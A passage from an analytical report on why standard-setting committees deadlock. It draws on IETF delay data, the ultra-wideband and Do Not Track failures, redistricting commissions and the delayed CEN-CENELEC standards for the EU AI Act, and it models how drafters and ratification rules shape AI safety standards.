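Choosing the better proposal with no delay would give 0.67. When the winner gets twice as much as the loser, waiting only just beats a coin toss, and when the winner gets three times as much, the coin toss does better. In the last column, a neutral member lets the two sides argue until a set date and then picks one proposal at random. This does better than both waiting and a coin toss wherever there is vested interest. If a year's delay reduces a standard's value by about 10%, the best date is after about 14 months in the middle row and 10 months in the bottom row. By then the weak proposals have probably been withdrawn, and choosing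 between two good ones isn't worth much more time.

The prospect of a coin toss doesn't tempt a side with a weak proposal to hold out. A rival that has lasted that long probably has a much better proposal, and the weak side gains more from the loser's share of a good standard than from the winner's share of a poor one.

The neutral member doesn't need to know which proposal is better. It could be a voter with no stake whose vote is decisive under a supermajority rule, or a government agency that will accept an industry consensus reached in time and otherwise make the choice itself. Farrell and Simcoe prefer these arrangements to an open lottery because a lottery might discourage people from adopting the result and encourage them to submit poor proposals.

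The results also depend on how much the proposals differ in quality. If a few might be far better than the rest, it can be best to let the contest run to the end. A company has the strongest incentive to improve its proposal when it knows in advance that the proposal will become the standard, and the weakest in an uninterrupted war of attrition. This is an argument for a single drafter, although her rivals then have no reason to propose anything.

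Farrell and Simcoe's analysis may not fully carry over to AI safety, because they assume that both sides prefer either standard to none. A developer that would rather have no testing rule can wait indefinitely, so its patience is not evidence of the quality of its draft. They also attribute willingness to wait entirely to quality. As they point out, small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, so a long wait may favour the large firms regardless of quality.

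The model also leaves out compromise. Many safety disputes can be settled that way, as when members who want three months and members who want twelve agree on six. But some questions have no middle position, such as whether evaluators must also test a model with its safeguards off. Finally, the figures include only the participants' gains. If a missing safety standard harms people who have no seat on the committee, the case for interrupting the argument is stronger than the table suggests.

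### Slowness, and how to tell it from bargaining

Farrell and Simcoe doubt that meeting more often does much to speed up a committee when the delay comes from bargaining. They cite the IEC's annual report for 1994, in which the IEC said it had cut approval and publication time by 60% while drafting time had stayed much the same.

Contested standards are often complicated too, so it is hard to tell how much of a committee's delay comes from bargaining. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010, published in an economics journal in 2012), Simcoe found a way to separate delay caused by bargaining from delay caused by complexity at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. IETF working groups decide by "rough consensus", and each group's chair judges when the group has reached it.

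Simcoe collected the drafts submitted to these groups from 1993 to 2003 and followed them until June 2008. His main sample has 2,601 drafts from 249 groups. Over that decade the IETF changed from a largely academic body into one where companies had a lot at stake. He measured the change with his "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of commercial addresses among the organisations on a group's mailing list.

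Commercial groups could be slower because companies fight over the result, or just because their problems are harder. The IETF's informational and experimental documents help separate these explanations. They go through the same review as standards but don't receive the IETF's endorsement, so nobody has much to gain by holding one up. A slow chair or a difficult technology should delay both kinds of document in the more commercial groups, whereas fights over the result should delay only the standards.

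Standards took 774 days on average, and unendorsed documents took 595. Both took longer as the years went by, but only standards took longer where the share of commercial participants was higher. Each percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to a standard, relative to an unendorsed document. The commercial share rose by about 30 points, which works out to nearly eight months of extra deliberation.

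Simcoe's alternative estimates of the difference range from 5.4 to 12.3 days per point. The effect was strongest in the areas closest to new applications, where companies had products to protect, and close to zero in some others. Standards with an academic or non-profit author also took about five months longer, again relative to the other documents. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to bargain with, since a company can give way on one standard in return for a concession on another.

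The comparison depends on nobody fighting over the unendorsed documents, which wasn't always true. One protocol went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard before the IETF published it as merely informational. If many contested drafts ended that way, Simcoe's main estimate is probably too low. He didn't assign drafts to groups at random, so something else may explain part of the pattern. But the result held when he compared documents within the same working group.

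The eight months measures only the effect of the increase in commercial participation. Companies already made up about half of the participants in 1993, so bargaining may account for more of the total delay. Some of the delay was also useful. Simcoe's model, unlike the war of attrition, lets members improve their proposals and offer concessions, so some waiting is worthwhile because the technology gets better. In his model, committees take too long only when members are fighting over who gains and concessions are also difficult to make.

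### Ultra-wideband and the 75% rule

The IEEE, an engineers' association whose committees write the Wi-Fi standards, approved a project in December 2002 to standardise ultra-wideband, a fast radio link for devices in the same room. The task group, 802.15.3a, narrowed the field to two designs, and a design needed 75% of the vote to win. According to eWeek, an Intel-led alliance called WiMedia backed one, and the chip maker Freescale and its UWB Forum backed the other.

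The procedure allowed the group to repeat the same argument. An IEEE flow diagram shows that when a design failed its confirmation vote, its sponsors answered the objections and the group voted again. If that vote failed too, the group went back to the last three proposals. By January 2005 it was preparing for one of these second votes. *Monterey Meeting Minutes* (Wineinger, 2005) records that the chair had introduced anonymous voting, mainly because members were voting in blocs. Opponents of Freescale's design had filed 26 sets of comments explaining their "no" votes. One opponent wanted to see a working link over ten metres, and the sponsors replied that the selection criteria didn't require a full hardware demonstration.

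On 19 January 2006 the group voted to disband, with 94.7% in favour. Microwave Journal's *UWB standardization collapses conflict moves to the market* called this probably the group's only consensus in at least two years. RCR Wireless News' *Plans for UWB standard end in acrimony* (2006) describes three years of animosity and repeated failures to reach 75% approval.

A month later, the chair gave IEEE staff his explanation in *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR* (Heile, 2006). He said that one camp would have moved forward with a joint proposal, but the other would not and had enough votes to block. He didn't say which camp was which. Microwave Journal blamed both, noting that neither would compromise even when a third company offered a solution that supported both designs.

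The group had two kinds of deadlock. The voting rule let just over a quarter of the members block either design, and each camp had a reason to wait for the other to give up. In the model, one camp eventually concedes, but here both left because each thought it could do better by selling products than by accepting the other's standard. Neither design caught on, and WiMedia handed its specifications to other groups in 2009 and then closed.

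In *Proposed action on 802.15.3a PAR withdrawal*, Heile warned the committee overseeing all the 802 groups that such collisions were happening "more and more" and that the 75% requirement made blocking relatively easy. Sherman (2006), under the same title, replied that the process should reduce either the gains from blocking or the ability to block. In the terms used above, he wanted a smaller *a* − *b* or a lower voting threshold.

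### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting that let people ask websites not to follow them around the web. W3C formed a group to standardise it in September 2011, according to the technology news site LWN. The group had to write one text defining the signal the browser sends and another defining what a website must do when it receives the signal. The second was much harder to agree on because advertisers made money from tracking.

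The group had largely finished the technical text by 2013, and all the major browsers offered the setting, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). But in September 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented much of the industry, walked out. W3C's chief executive promised to continue "with renewed momentum", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*, although a co-chair who had just left doubted that the group would succeed. The remaining members then answered a poll on whether to go on. Consumer Watchdog reported that two of the three co-chairs favoured finishing the signal first and leaving the other questions for later.

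The technical text became a Candidate Recommendation, a late stage at W3C, in August 2015, and the companion text followed in April 2016. The final version of *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) lists five editors, four of whom had left by the end of 2014. W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because, according to its *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, too few had deployed the standard to justify taking it further.

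No single vote marks the point where this group failed, as one did for ultra-wideband, because the chairs of W3C groups settle disputes largely by weighing the objections to each option. The group completed both texts, but it never got the agreement of the companies that would have had to change their behaviour.

The war-of-attrition model helps explain the deadlock. Each month without a standard meant another month of tracking for the people who objected to it, while advertisers lost almost nothing because they could carry on as before. A side that loses nothing by waiting has no reason to concede. Some AI safety standards have the same weakness, since a developer that dislikes a proposed test can keep releasing models while the committee argues about it. The developer has more reason to concede if customers or insurers start to insist on a standard, or if the law imposes something worse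 in the meantime.

### Two redistricting commissions

Redistricting commissions, which draw electoral districts in some American states, face a similar problem, but they have a legal deadline and someone else takes over if they fail.

Virginia's voters created their redistricting commission in 2020. It had eight legislators and eight citizens, with the parties evenly represented in both groups. A map needed at least six votes in each group, so three members of either group could block it. The commission hired two teams of map-drawers, one for each party, and couldn't agree on whose map to start from. After tied votes on 8 October 2021, three Democratic members walked out, and the commission later missed its deadlines for both the state legislative and congressional maps. On 19 November the Supreme Court of Virginia appointed two experts, Bernard Grofman from the Democrats' nominees and Sean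 Trende from the Republicans'. They drew one set of maps together, and the court approved the final version on 28 December.

New York's redistricting commission had ten members. Legislative leaders of each party appointed four, and those eight chose two more from outside both parties. A plan needed seven votes. On 3 January 2022 the commission split five to five and sent two rival plans to the legislature, which rejected both. The commission then failed to send a second plan, so the legislature drew its own maps. On 27 April the state's highest court, in *Harkenrider v. Hochul*, struck down the maps for Congress and the state Senate, partly because the legislature had no authority to act without that second plan. Jonathan Cervas, an expert appointed by the trial judge, drew new maps, which the judge adopted in May.

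Both replacements were quick. Grofman and Trende took less than six weeks, though they could draw on public comments the commission had already collected. They were two people, one from each party's list, so their success doesn't show that the drafter must be a single person. Unlike the commissioners, they had no seats to defend and answered to a court that could refuse their work.

The fallback may have made agreement less likely. Democrats controlled New York's legislature and could hope to draw the maps if the commission failed, which gave the members they had appointed less reason to compromise. In Virginia, some Democrats had opposed the commission from the beginning because they expected the court to favour Republicans. A fallback puts pressure on both sides only if neither expects to gain from it. Farrell and Simcoe's neutral member meets this condition by definition, but a real neutral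 member has to persuade people of their neutrality.

New York's commission got another chance when the court ordered it to submit the missing congressional plan. In February 2024 it approved one by nine votes to one. The plan changed little, which must have made it easier to agree on. But the legislature rejected it and passed its own.

### How often commissions fail

These four cases are well known because they went wrong. Committees that finish their work without a fight rarely make the news. Famous failures can help explain how deadlocks happen, but estimating how often they happen requires counting the successes as well.

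Successes are easy to find, even alongside failures. Network Computing's *UWB Derails But Wi-Fi Stays On Track* (2006) reported that at the same meeting in Hawaii where the ultra-wideband group gave up, rival groups working on a faster version of Wi-Fi agreed unanimously on a compromise draft. Work on that standard, 802.11n, was slow but didn't deadlock. It finished in 2009, and the standard then went into a vast number of devices.

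A sister group, 802.15.4a, was also working on ultra-wideband, but for slower devices. It put two optional designs in its standard instead of choosing between them. IEEE reports votes of 158 to 19 with 19 abstentions in the working group, and 96 to 2 with 13 abstentions in the wider ballot. The standard was approved on 22 March 2007, and later versions of its ultra-wideband design now help phones locate lost keys. California's 14-member redistricting commission, which includes four people from outside the two main parties, also avoided deadlock, approving its maps unanimously in December 2021.

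Simcoe's IETF data come closest to a deadlock rate because they include drafts that failed. Of the 249 working groups, 25 (10%) published nothing, and of the 2,601 drafts, 933 (36%) expired. He left out another 920 drafts that nobody revised, of which the IETF published only 79. If those are included, about half of all drafts went unpublished.

Neither figure measures how often groups deadlock. People also drop drafts because they lose interest or a better idea comes along, and a group can publish several minor documents while still stuck on the one that matters. Committees can hide a deadlock by writing a vague clause or leaving out the disputed subject. Some committees never start because the people who would have to agree can see that they won't.

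One in ten is probably too optimistic for AI safety. Most people at the IETF need a common standard for their products to work together at all, so even the losing side gains something from an agreement. A company can sell an AI model without a common safety standard. But safety requirements are often easier to compromise on than radio designs. The committees now writing AI standards are too new to show which of these differences matters more.

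### What a commission offers in return

A single drafter avoids most of this trouble, so a commission has to offer something she can't, such as broader knowledge. Suppose a draft testing rule has a loophole, and any one expert has a 30% chance of spotting it. If seven experts read the draft independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 92%. The chance is lower if they all come from similar companies and share the same blind spots, so it matters who can afford to attend.

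Consultation can supply much of the same knowledge, as NIST tries to do with its zero drafts. But drafters can ignore consultation responses, while a commission member who finds a loophole can refuse to agree until the others close it. She can also use that power to hold up a good text, and the other members can't always tell whether the flaw she objects to is real.

A commission also tests its compromises before they take effect. When companies that could have blocked a text accept it, they show that they can probably follow it, and they give up some of their excuses for ignoring it later. A drafter working alone has to guess whether companies will follow a rule, and may write a better one that they won't use. The Do Not Track group failed this test when the advertisers left. It finished its text, but few websites ever honoured the signal.

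## The European committee for AI Act standards

JTC 21, the joint committee that writes the AI Act's standards for CEN and CENELEC, worked by consensus from its start in 2021. In October 2025, six months after its first deadline, its supervising boards asked it to give six unfinished drafts to a small group of its own experts. Only the drafter was meant to change, not the subjects, so the case is close to a direct comparison between a commission and a single drafter. However, other things changed at the same time, and most of the results aren't in yet.

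### Two requests and two deadlines

The European Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of April 2025. The final text didn't appear until July 2024, which left the committee about nine months to adapt its drafts. The public enquiry and the Formal Vote would have taken 20 weeks of that. With about five months left for drafting and dealing with comments, the committee would probably have been late even without disagreements.

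The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes a newsletter for JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness. The April 2025 issue, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8*, forecast that drafts would enter public consultation one after another over the summer, but warned of delays. None of the requested standards entered public consultation before the autumn.

In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one that matched the final Act, and the deadline moved to August 2026. The first high-risk duties were due to start that month, so companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards even if JTC 21 delivered them on time. The committee's secretariat soon expected to need longer. In slides for national officials, it projected only the "first standards" for the third or fourth quarter of 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025).

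### Why the committee was late

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the December edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that the committee has five working groups and that 17 partner or liaison organisations can also comment on drafts.

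The secretariat told national officials that the standards were late because they were technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus among so many interests took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. At Copenhagen the Commission attributed most of the delay to a shortage of technical expertise. Even a committee with 200 participants can lack people who can write a testable clause about a subject such as bias in training data. In December 2025 the group working on datasets was still asking for contributions and had no working draft.

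Neither the secretariat nor the Commission described the delay as a fight between interests, but neither is neutral. The secretariat depends on the members' goodwill, and the Commission had set a first deadline that was hard to meet.

According to the newsletters, the group on risk management was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft. The group on trustworthiness got approval for new scopes for its two standards only in autumn 2025, more than two years after the first request. Participants also expected gaps and overlaps between the working groups' texts and set up a forum to look for them.

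The cybersecurity draft ran into a different problem, objections from the Commission. By November 2025 the drafting team had settled matters with the other groups and sent the draft to the Commission for a preview before the public enquiry. By December the Commission had listed the improvements it needed before it could accept the text as a harmonised standard, and the team was thoroughly rewriting the draft. Members may also have disagreed about the draft, but the Commission's objections led to the rewrite.

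The Commission had already tried to catch such problems early. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, according to the Commission's reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. At Copenhagen it confirmed that it would assess every requested standard before the enquiry. The extra check can delay a draft, but finding the same fault after publication would cause a longer delay.

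### The measures of October 2025

The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, on which the national members have delegates, began by clearing the committee's desk. On 30 September 2025 they postponed any new project that the Commission hadn't asked for until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. At their meeting of 14 to 16 October they went further and adopted two exceptional measures, which the November edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists separately:

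- **Drafting:** JTC 21 should form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The group would then send each text to the responsible working group "for information and final comments".
- **Voting:** if the public enquiry vote on a draft was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a Formal Vote.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* refers to one drafting group, while ETUC refers to several. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) links direct publication to the six delayed drafts. On ETUC's account, direct publication could also apply to a standard that the small drafting group had never worked on.

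A working group's experts normally have to reach consensus before their draft moves on. The October decision let them comment on the six drafts but didn't require their agreement. That put the small group close to the position of a single drafter, except that CEN-CENELEC didn't say who would decide if the small group's members disagreed.

A committee could already skip the Formal Vote if it accepted no technical changes after the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's voting measure added that when the vote was skipped, JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, which it would begin preparing straight after publication. A national body can ordinarily vote yes in an enquiry and ask for a correction, but under the new procedure a yes vote meant accepting the text as it stood until the standard was revised.

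The enquiry has become an accept-or-reject vote. Suppose a national body likes a draft on bias except for one clause, which lets the provider choose which groups of people to test for. It can vote yes and accept the clause, or vote no and risk leaving companies without a standard. While the high-risk duties were still due in August 2026, having no standard was an unattractive outcome, so a drafter could expect members to accept clauses that they would otherwise have sent back.

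### Objections and the reply

On 23 October, MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key people in the work had already spoken out against the move. The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) describes committee members' warnings that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Critics objected to the smaller drafting group and the missing steps, and some drafters thought the faster process would probably do serious harm to standardisation.

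CMS doesn't name the objectors, so it's hard to tell whether they were defending a principle or their own influence. Either way, an expert who spends two years negotiating a clause has a reasonable complaint if a smaller group can then rewrite it without her agreement.

CEN-CENELEC replied that the step was "exceptional and temporary" and that it had decided on it in consultation with its institutional partners and the organisations that represent groups such as consumers, workers and small businesses. It added that the working groups would still see each draft and that the public enquiry would remain open to everyone.

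The reply is right that nobody lost the chance to comment, but it is less convincing about what a comment would achieve. A comment that can change only the second edition does not help people affected by the first. The fact that the measure is temporary also helps little, because companies will build their compliance systems around the first editions, and changing those systems later costs money.

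The boards had also changed the procedure without giving the experts in the working groups a say, though the national bodies had one through their delegates. After some of these experts raised concerns, JTC 21's chair worked with the convenors and project leaders on an implementation plan meant to take account of those concerns. The calendar presented at Copenhagen a month later still included meetings for resolving comments, with strict time limits. The ordinary rules require a Formal Vote if the committee makes technical changes in such meetings after an enquiry. JTC 21 may therefore have applied the voting measure less strictly in practice.

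### The first standard

The small drafting group had no part in the one requested standard that JTC 21 is known to have finished. The standard covers quality management, meaning the procedures and records that a provider needs to keep control of its AI systems throughout their life. The responsible working group agreed unanimously on the draft, prEN 18286, on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began their meeting.

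The public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted the text as EN 18286:2026 on 12 July, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The adoption came 15 months after the original deadline but met the second one.

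| Stage of EN 18286 | End of stage | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| From the Commission's first request to an agreed draft | 14 October 2025 | 29 months |
| To the end of the public enquiry | 22 January 2026 | 3 months |
| To adoption | 12 July 2026 | 6 months |
| To citation in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | 3 months |

About 70% of the 41 months passed before there was an agreed draft. Skipping an eight-week vote could not have shortened the total much. Leaving the enquiry comments for a later edition could have saved more, perhaps most of the six months before adoption, but the people who had found faults in the text would have had to wait for that edition to have them addressed.

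It isn't clear whether CEN and CENELEC skipped the Formal Vote for EN 18286. Neither their publication notice, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), nor Digital Policy Alert's timeline mentions a vote. The dates hint that they didn't use the quickest version of the October procedure, since nearly six months would be a long time if the committee had decided not to change the text. It is also enough time to work through the comments and then vote for eight weeks. However, translation and the Commission's checks may have taken up some of that time.

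CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, welcomed the standard's approval and had contributed to the text from the beginning.

A provider that follows the harmonised standard EN 18286 is presumed to conform with Article 17 of the AI Act, which covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC exaggerated when it wrote that "this standard changes everything", because providers still have no harmonised standard for how accurate a system must be or how to test it for bias.

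### The six delayed drafts

CEN-CENELEC's statement doesn't name the six drafts. CMS says the fast-tracked ones deal with trustworthiness, datasets and bias. That accounts for four, because the trustworthiness standard has two parts. Nannini and colleagues list seven main drafts, which leaves six without prEN 18286. The matching number may be a coincidence, since the drafts on computer vision and conformity assessment were also unfinished. The table shows the status of the six main drafts other than prEN 18286 two months after the boards' decision, as ETUC reported it.

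| Draft | Subject | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Group finishing its review of over 400 reconsideration requests; draft due mid-December |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Committee ballot starting; enquiry expected on 23 January 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Committee ballot starting; enquiry expected on 11 February 2026 |
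| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Thorough redraft under way; comment resolution expected to last until the end of January |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | No working draft yet; one expected in late 2025 or early 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | No working draft yet; one expected in late 2025 or early 2026 |

The best evidence that the small group helped comes from the two trustworthiness drafts, which CMS had listed among the fast-tracked texts. ETUC wrote in December that work on them was "significantly speeding up". CMS had also listed the drafts on datasets and bias, but these showed no similar gain. In November the working group tentatively promised working drafts of both for December, but a month later the expected date was "late 2025, early 2026".

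The risk management and cybersecurity drafts seem to have stayed with their usual authors. In *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, CEN-CENELEC expected the risk management draft to enter public enquiry soon after the Copenhagen meeting. The working group had saved time by moving some material to a separate catalogue of risks, to be started in 2026, but companies that want to know which risks to look for will have to wait for that catalogue.

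According to Nannini and colleagues, who used the committee's January documents, none of the six had entered public enquiry by early 2026. The trustworthiness drafts may have entered it soon afterwards. But on 21 October 2026, a year after the boards' decision, the European Parliament's research service, which produced *AI Act* (2025), updated its timeline and found that every requested standard except EN 18286 was still in development. On 2 December, Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) still described the citation of EN 18286 as the first for the AI Act and mentioned no second.

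CEN-CENELEC introduced the measures to have the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026, but most of the standards now look unlikely to meet that deadline. The small group may have saved months of drafting on trustworthiness, so the delay doesn't prove that it failed, but a year later it had not produced a published standard.

Nannini and colleagues note that researchers published detailed surveys of attacks on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using other software) too late for the cybersecurity drafting cycle. The January working documents didn't yet reflect these findings. If JTC 21 also defers enquiry comments to a second edition, the first could already be out of date when it is published.

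### The postponement of the high-risk duties

The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

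The regulation's preamble gives the late standards as one reason, alongside missing guidance and delays in setting up national authorities, so JTC 21 is only partly responsible. EU lawmakers could also have let the duties apply without the standards, which are voluntary. Each provider would then have had to work out for itself what the Act required, and according to the preamble, the extra cost would have been too high.

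The delay leaves people who face decisions by these systems without the Act's protection for at least 16 more months. For some it will be much longer, because a type of system already on the market when the duties begin can stay on sale without meeting them, provided its design doesn't change significantly. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could go on selling the same version to private employers for years.

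The postponement also affected how much reason members of JTC 21 had to finish the standards. While the duties were certain to start in August 2026, a company without a standard would have had no easy way to show that it met them, so it had good reason to want the work finished. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the duties once standards and other support were available, and in any case by 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Under that rule, a company that disliked the duties could have gained time from delays in the committee, but only up to those dates. Lawmakers kept the dates and dropped the link to the standards, so a delay in the committee does not itself postpone the duties. But lawmakers have postponed them once, and a company may reasonably guess that they could do so again.

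### Conflict or slowness

The delay looks more like a shortage of people who could write a draft, as the Commission said, than deliberate stalling. Having a motive to stall isn't evidence that anyone did. Members need a draft before they can block it or prolong negotiations over it, and in December 2025 the groups on datasets and bias had no working draft.

Comparing documents that are worth fighting over with documents that aren't, as Simcoe did for internet standards, gives weak evidence in the other direction. JTC 21 was also writing a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, which the Commission had not requested. That standard entered public enquiry on 18 September 2025, before any of the requested ones. But it is only one document, and it was probably easier to write.

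EN 18286 complicates the comparison because its working group reached unanimity even though the standard has full legal weight, so high stakes alone didn't prevent agreement. Quality management standards have existed since the 1980s, which gave its drafters far more to copy than the drafters on bias had. The standard also mostly requires companies to have procedures and follow them, which gives companies less to resist than a required level of accuracy would. One would therefore expect a unanimous vote whether the other groups were struggling with a harder task or a sharper conflict.

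On balance, the delay came more from slowness than from conflict. The law was late, the subject was new, many of the drafters were inexperienced, and the Commission sent back at least one text that its drafters thought was nearly ready. Conflict probably added to the delay on trustworthiness and bias, where CMS reports that consensus was especially difficult. Outsiders can't measure how much, because the committee doesn't publish its minutes. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) is about this lack of openness.

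The decision has weakened consent only modestly so far. Experts protested, but there seems to have been no walkout like the advertisers' departure from the Do Not Track group. Consumer, trade union and small-business organisations all attended the Copenhagen plenary a month after the decision. The national bodies' vote on the text that the small group wrote will be a harder test of consent.

If inexperience was the main problem, giving the drafts to a few experienced writers was a sensible remedy, but the boards didn't also need to take away the working groups' right to withhold agreement. They could have let these writers draft the texts and still asked the working groups for consensus within a time limit. That might have added some weeks to each draft, but it would have answered the objectors' main complaint.

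## Ratifying by amendment, by a vote on the whole, or by default

In October 2025, the boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the drafter and, by leaving enquiry comments for a second edition, also turned the enquiry into an accept-or-reject vote. A ratification rule can affect a standard as much as its drafter does. With the same drafter and the same seven voters as before, different rules can produce a testing requirement anywhere from 2 to 8.

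### Seven voters, three rules

The seven members' ideal points run from 2 to 8, the drafter's is 9, and the existing rule is at 2. In an accept-or-reject vote by simple majority, the drafter gets 8, as before. Under open amendment, any member can move to replace the 8 with a 5. That amendment wins by five votes to two, and no further amendment can beat it. The amended text then defeats the existing rule, again by five to two.

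When members can only amend the draft, the old rule doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose an amendment needs five of the seven votes. If the drafter sets the strictness at 6, two members want a stricter text and four want a laxer one, so neither side has enough votes to change it. The same is true of any draft from 4 to 6. If she writes 7, the five most lenient members can move the text to anything above 5, and she may end up with less than 6, so she writes 6.

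The table extends this to other thresholds. In the two middle columns, the threshold is the number of votes needed to pass the final text, and under open amendment each amendment needs only four votes. In the last column, the threshold is the number of votes needed to amend.

| Votes needed, out of seven | Accept-or-reject | Open amendment | Amendment-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
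| 6 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 (no change) | 2 (no change) | 8 |

As the threshold rises, the results in the two middle columns fall back to the old rule, while those in the last column move towards what the drafter wants. This is because a high threshold protects whatever applies when a vote fails, which is the old rule under ordinary ratification and the draft under amendment-only ratification. The drafts that nobody can amend are those in the blocking interval, which kept old rules in place in the earlier example.

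Amendment-only ratification therefore removes deadlock by moving power to the drafter, and it moves more power when amendments need more votes. A drafter who wanted a rule of 1 would write 4 if amendments needed five votes, and replacing a strict drafter with a lax one would move the rule by two steps. The difference would be four steps with six votes and six steps with unanimity. This gives members good reason to contest the choice of drafter.

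If a simple majority can amend, the drafter has no power in this example, and there is still no deadlock. This is the best result in the table for the members as a group, but it requires them to vote for amendments that are only their second choice. If the members who want 4 and the members who want 6 each reject the other's amendment, a draft at 8 stands.

It also matters who can propose amendments. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) studies legislatures in which an agenda setter makes the proposals. It finds that, under every voting rule, the outcome is essentially the same whether the first accepted proposal ends the debate or the setter can keep revising it. A right to amend does little for its holders if only the drafter can put changes to a vote. National bodies at ISO and CEN are partly in this position during an enquiry.

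### What a ratifier can learn from a draft

So far, each member has known how strict a rule they wanted. In AI safety they may not, because the answer depends on how dangerous the models are, which the drafter may have studied much more closely. Gilligan and Krehbiel analysed this situation in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (1987). They began with the US House of Representatives, which since the late 19th century has often voted on its committees' bills under procedures that forbid amendments. The House sets its own procedures, so they asked why a majority would agree to limit what it can do.

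Gilligan and Krehbiel's explanation is that a committee that expects the House to rewrite its bill has less reason to study the subject, and less reason to reveal what it finds. Their model has four steps:

1. The ratifier chooses between open amendment and an accept-or-reject vote, and commits to that choice.
2. The drafter decides whether to pay for research into the consequences of different rules. The ratifier can see whether she did the research but not what she found.
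3. The drafter writes a text.
4. The ratifier infers what it can from the text, then amends it or votes on it.

An earlier model shows how much a ratifier can infer when it is free to rewrite the draft. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that an expert whose interests differ from the listener's in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth.

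Suppose the amount of testing that models need is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The ratifier wants a rule that requires exactly that amount, and the drafter wants one that requires 0.1 more. Each party's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the actual rule and the one it wants.

The ratifier can't trust an exact figure from a drafter who wants the rule set 0.1 above the need. If the need is 0.5 and the ratifier believes whatever she writes, she writes 0.6. A ratifier who expects this subtracts 0.1, so she writes 0.7, and so on. But she can credibly say whether the need is below or above 0.3. If she says "below", the ratifier sets the rule at 0.15, the middle of that range, and if she says "above", at 0.65. When the need is exactly 0.3, she wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she gains nothing by lying. When the need is lower, she prefers 0.15, and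 when it is higher, she prefers 0.65. Dividing the range into three parts would work only if the rule she wanted were less than about 0.083 above the one the ratifier wanted.

A ratifier that is free to amend ends up with a less accurate rule. The next table gives the typical miss (the square root of the average squared miss) under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Ratifier's typical miss |
|---|---|
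| No expert: the ratifier sets the rule at 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Open amendment | 0.18 |
| Accept-or-reject, with no testing if the ratifier refuses | 0.13 |
| The draft takes effect unchanged | 0.10 |

The accept-or-reject figure comes from one of several equilibria of the example. In this one, the drafter gets exactly what she wants whenever the need is above 0.3, because the ratifier prefers a rule that is 0.1 too strict to no rule. For needs between 0.1 and 0.3 she writes 0.4, and below 0.1 no rule passes. Amendment-only ratification with a high threshold gives results close to those in the last row. The ratifier gets a rule that is always slightly too strict, but is better off than if it had kept the right to rewrite.

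Research is also worth more to the drafter when the ratifier can't change her draft. Measured in squared misses, learning the need is worth about 0.053 to her under open amendment and 0.083 if her draft takes effect unchanged. If the effort of doing the research is equivalent to 0.07, she does it only in the second case. A ratifier that kept its right to amend would then learn nothing from her, and the outcome would be the one in the first row.

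These advantages disappear if the drafter's aims are too different from the ratifier's. If she wants 0.3 more than the ratifier, the typical miss is 0.29 under open amendment, because she can't credibly reveal anything, and 0.30 if her draft takes effect. Gilligan and Krehbiel likewise found that the ratifier benefits from limiting amendments as long as the two sides' preferences aren't extremely different and research isn't too expensive.

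*The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) makes a case for the accept-or-reject vote even when the drafter always wants more, whatever the facts. This works only if the ratifier commits in advance to how often it will veto each possible proposal. A national standards body could hardly do that, since it might have to reject a text it would rather accept.

All these results assume that the ratifier cannot check the drafter's evidence. If the drafter publishes her test results and someone else can repeat the tests, the ratifier can find out independently what is needed and keep the right to amend. The argument for restricting amendments is strongest when the evidence is confidential, as when a drafter has seen a developer's internal tests. In those cases, outsiders are also least able to tell how far the drafter's aims differ from theirs.

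### Two experts who disagree

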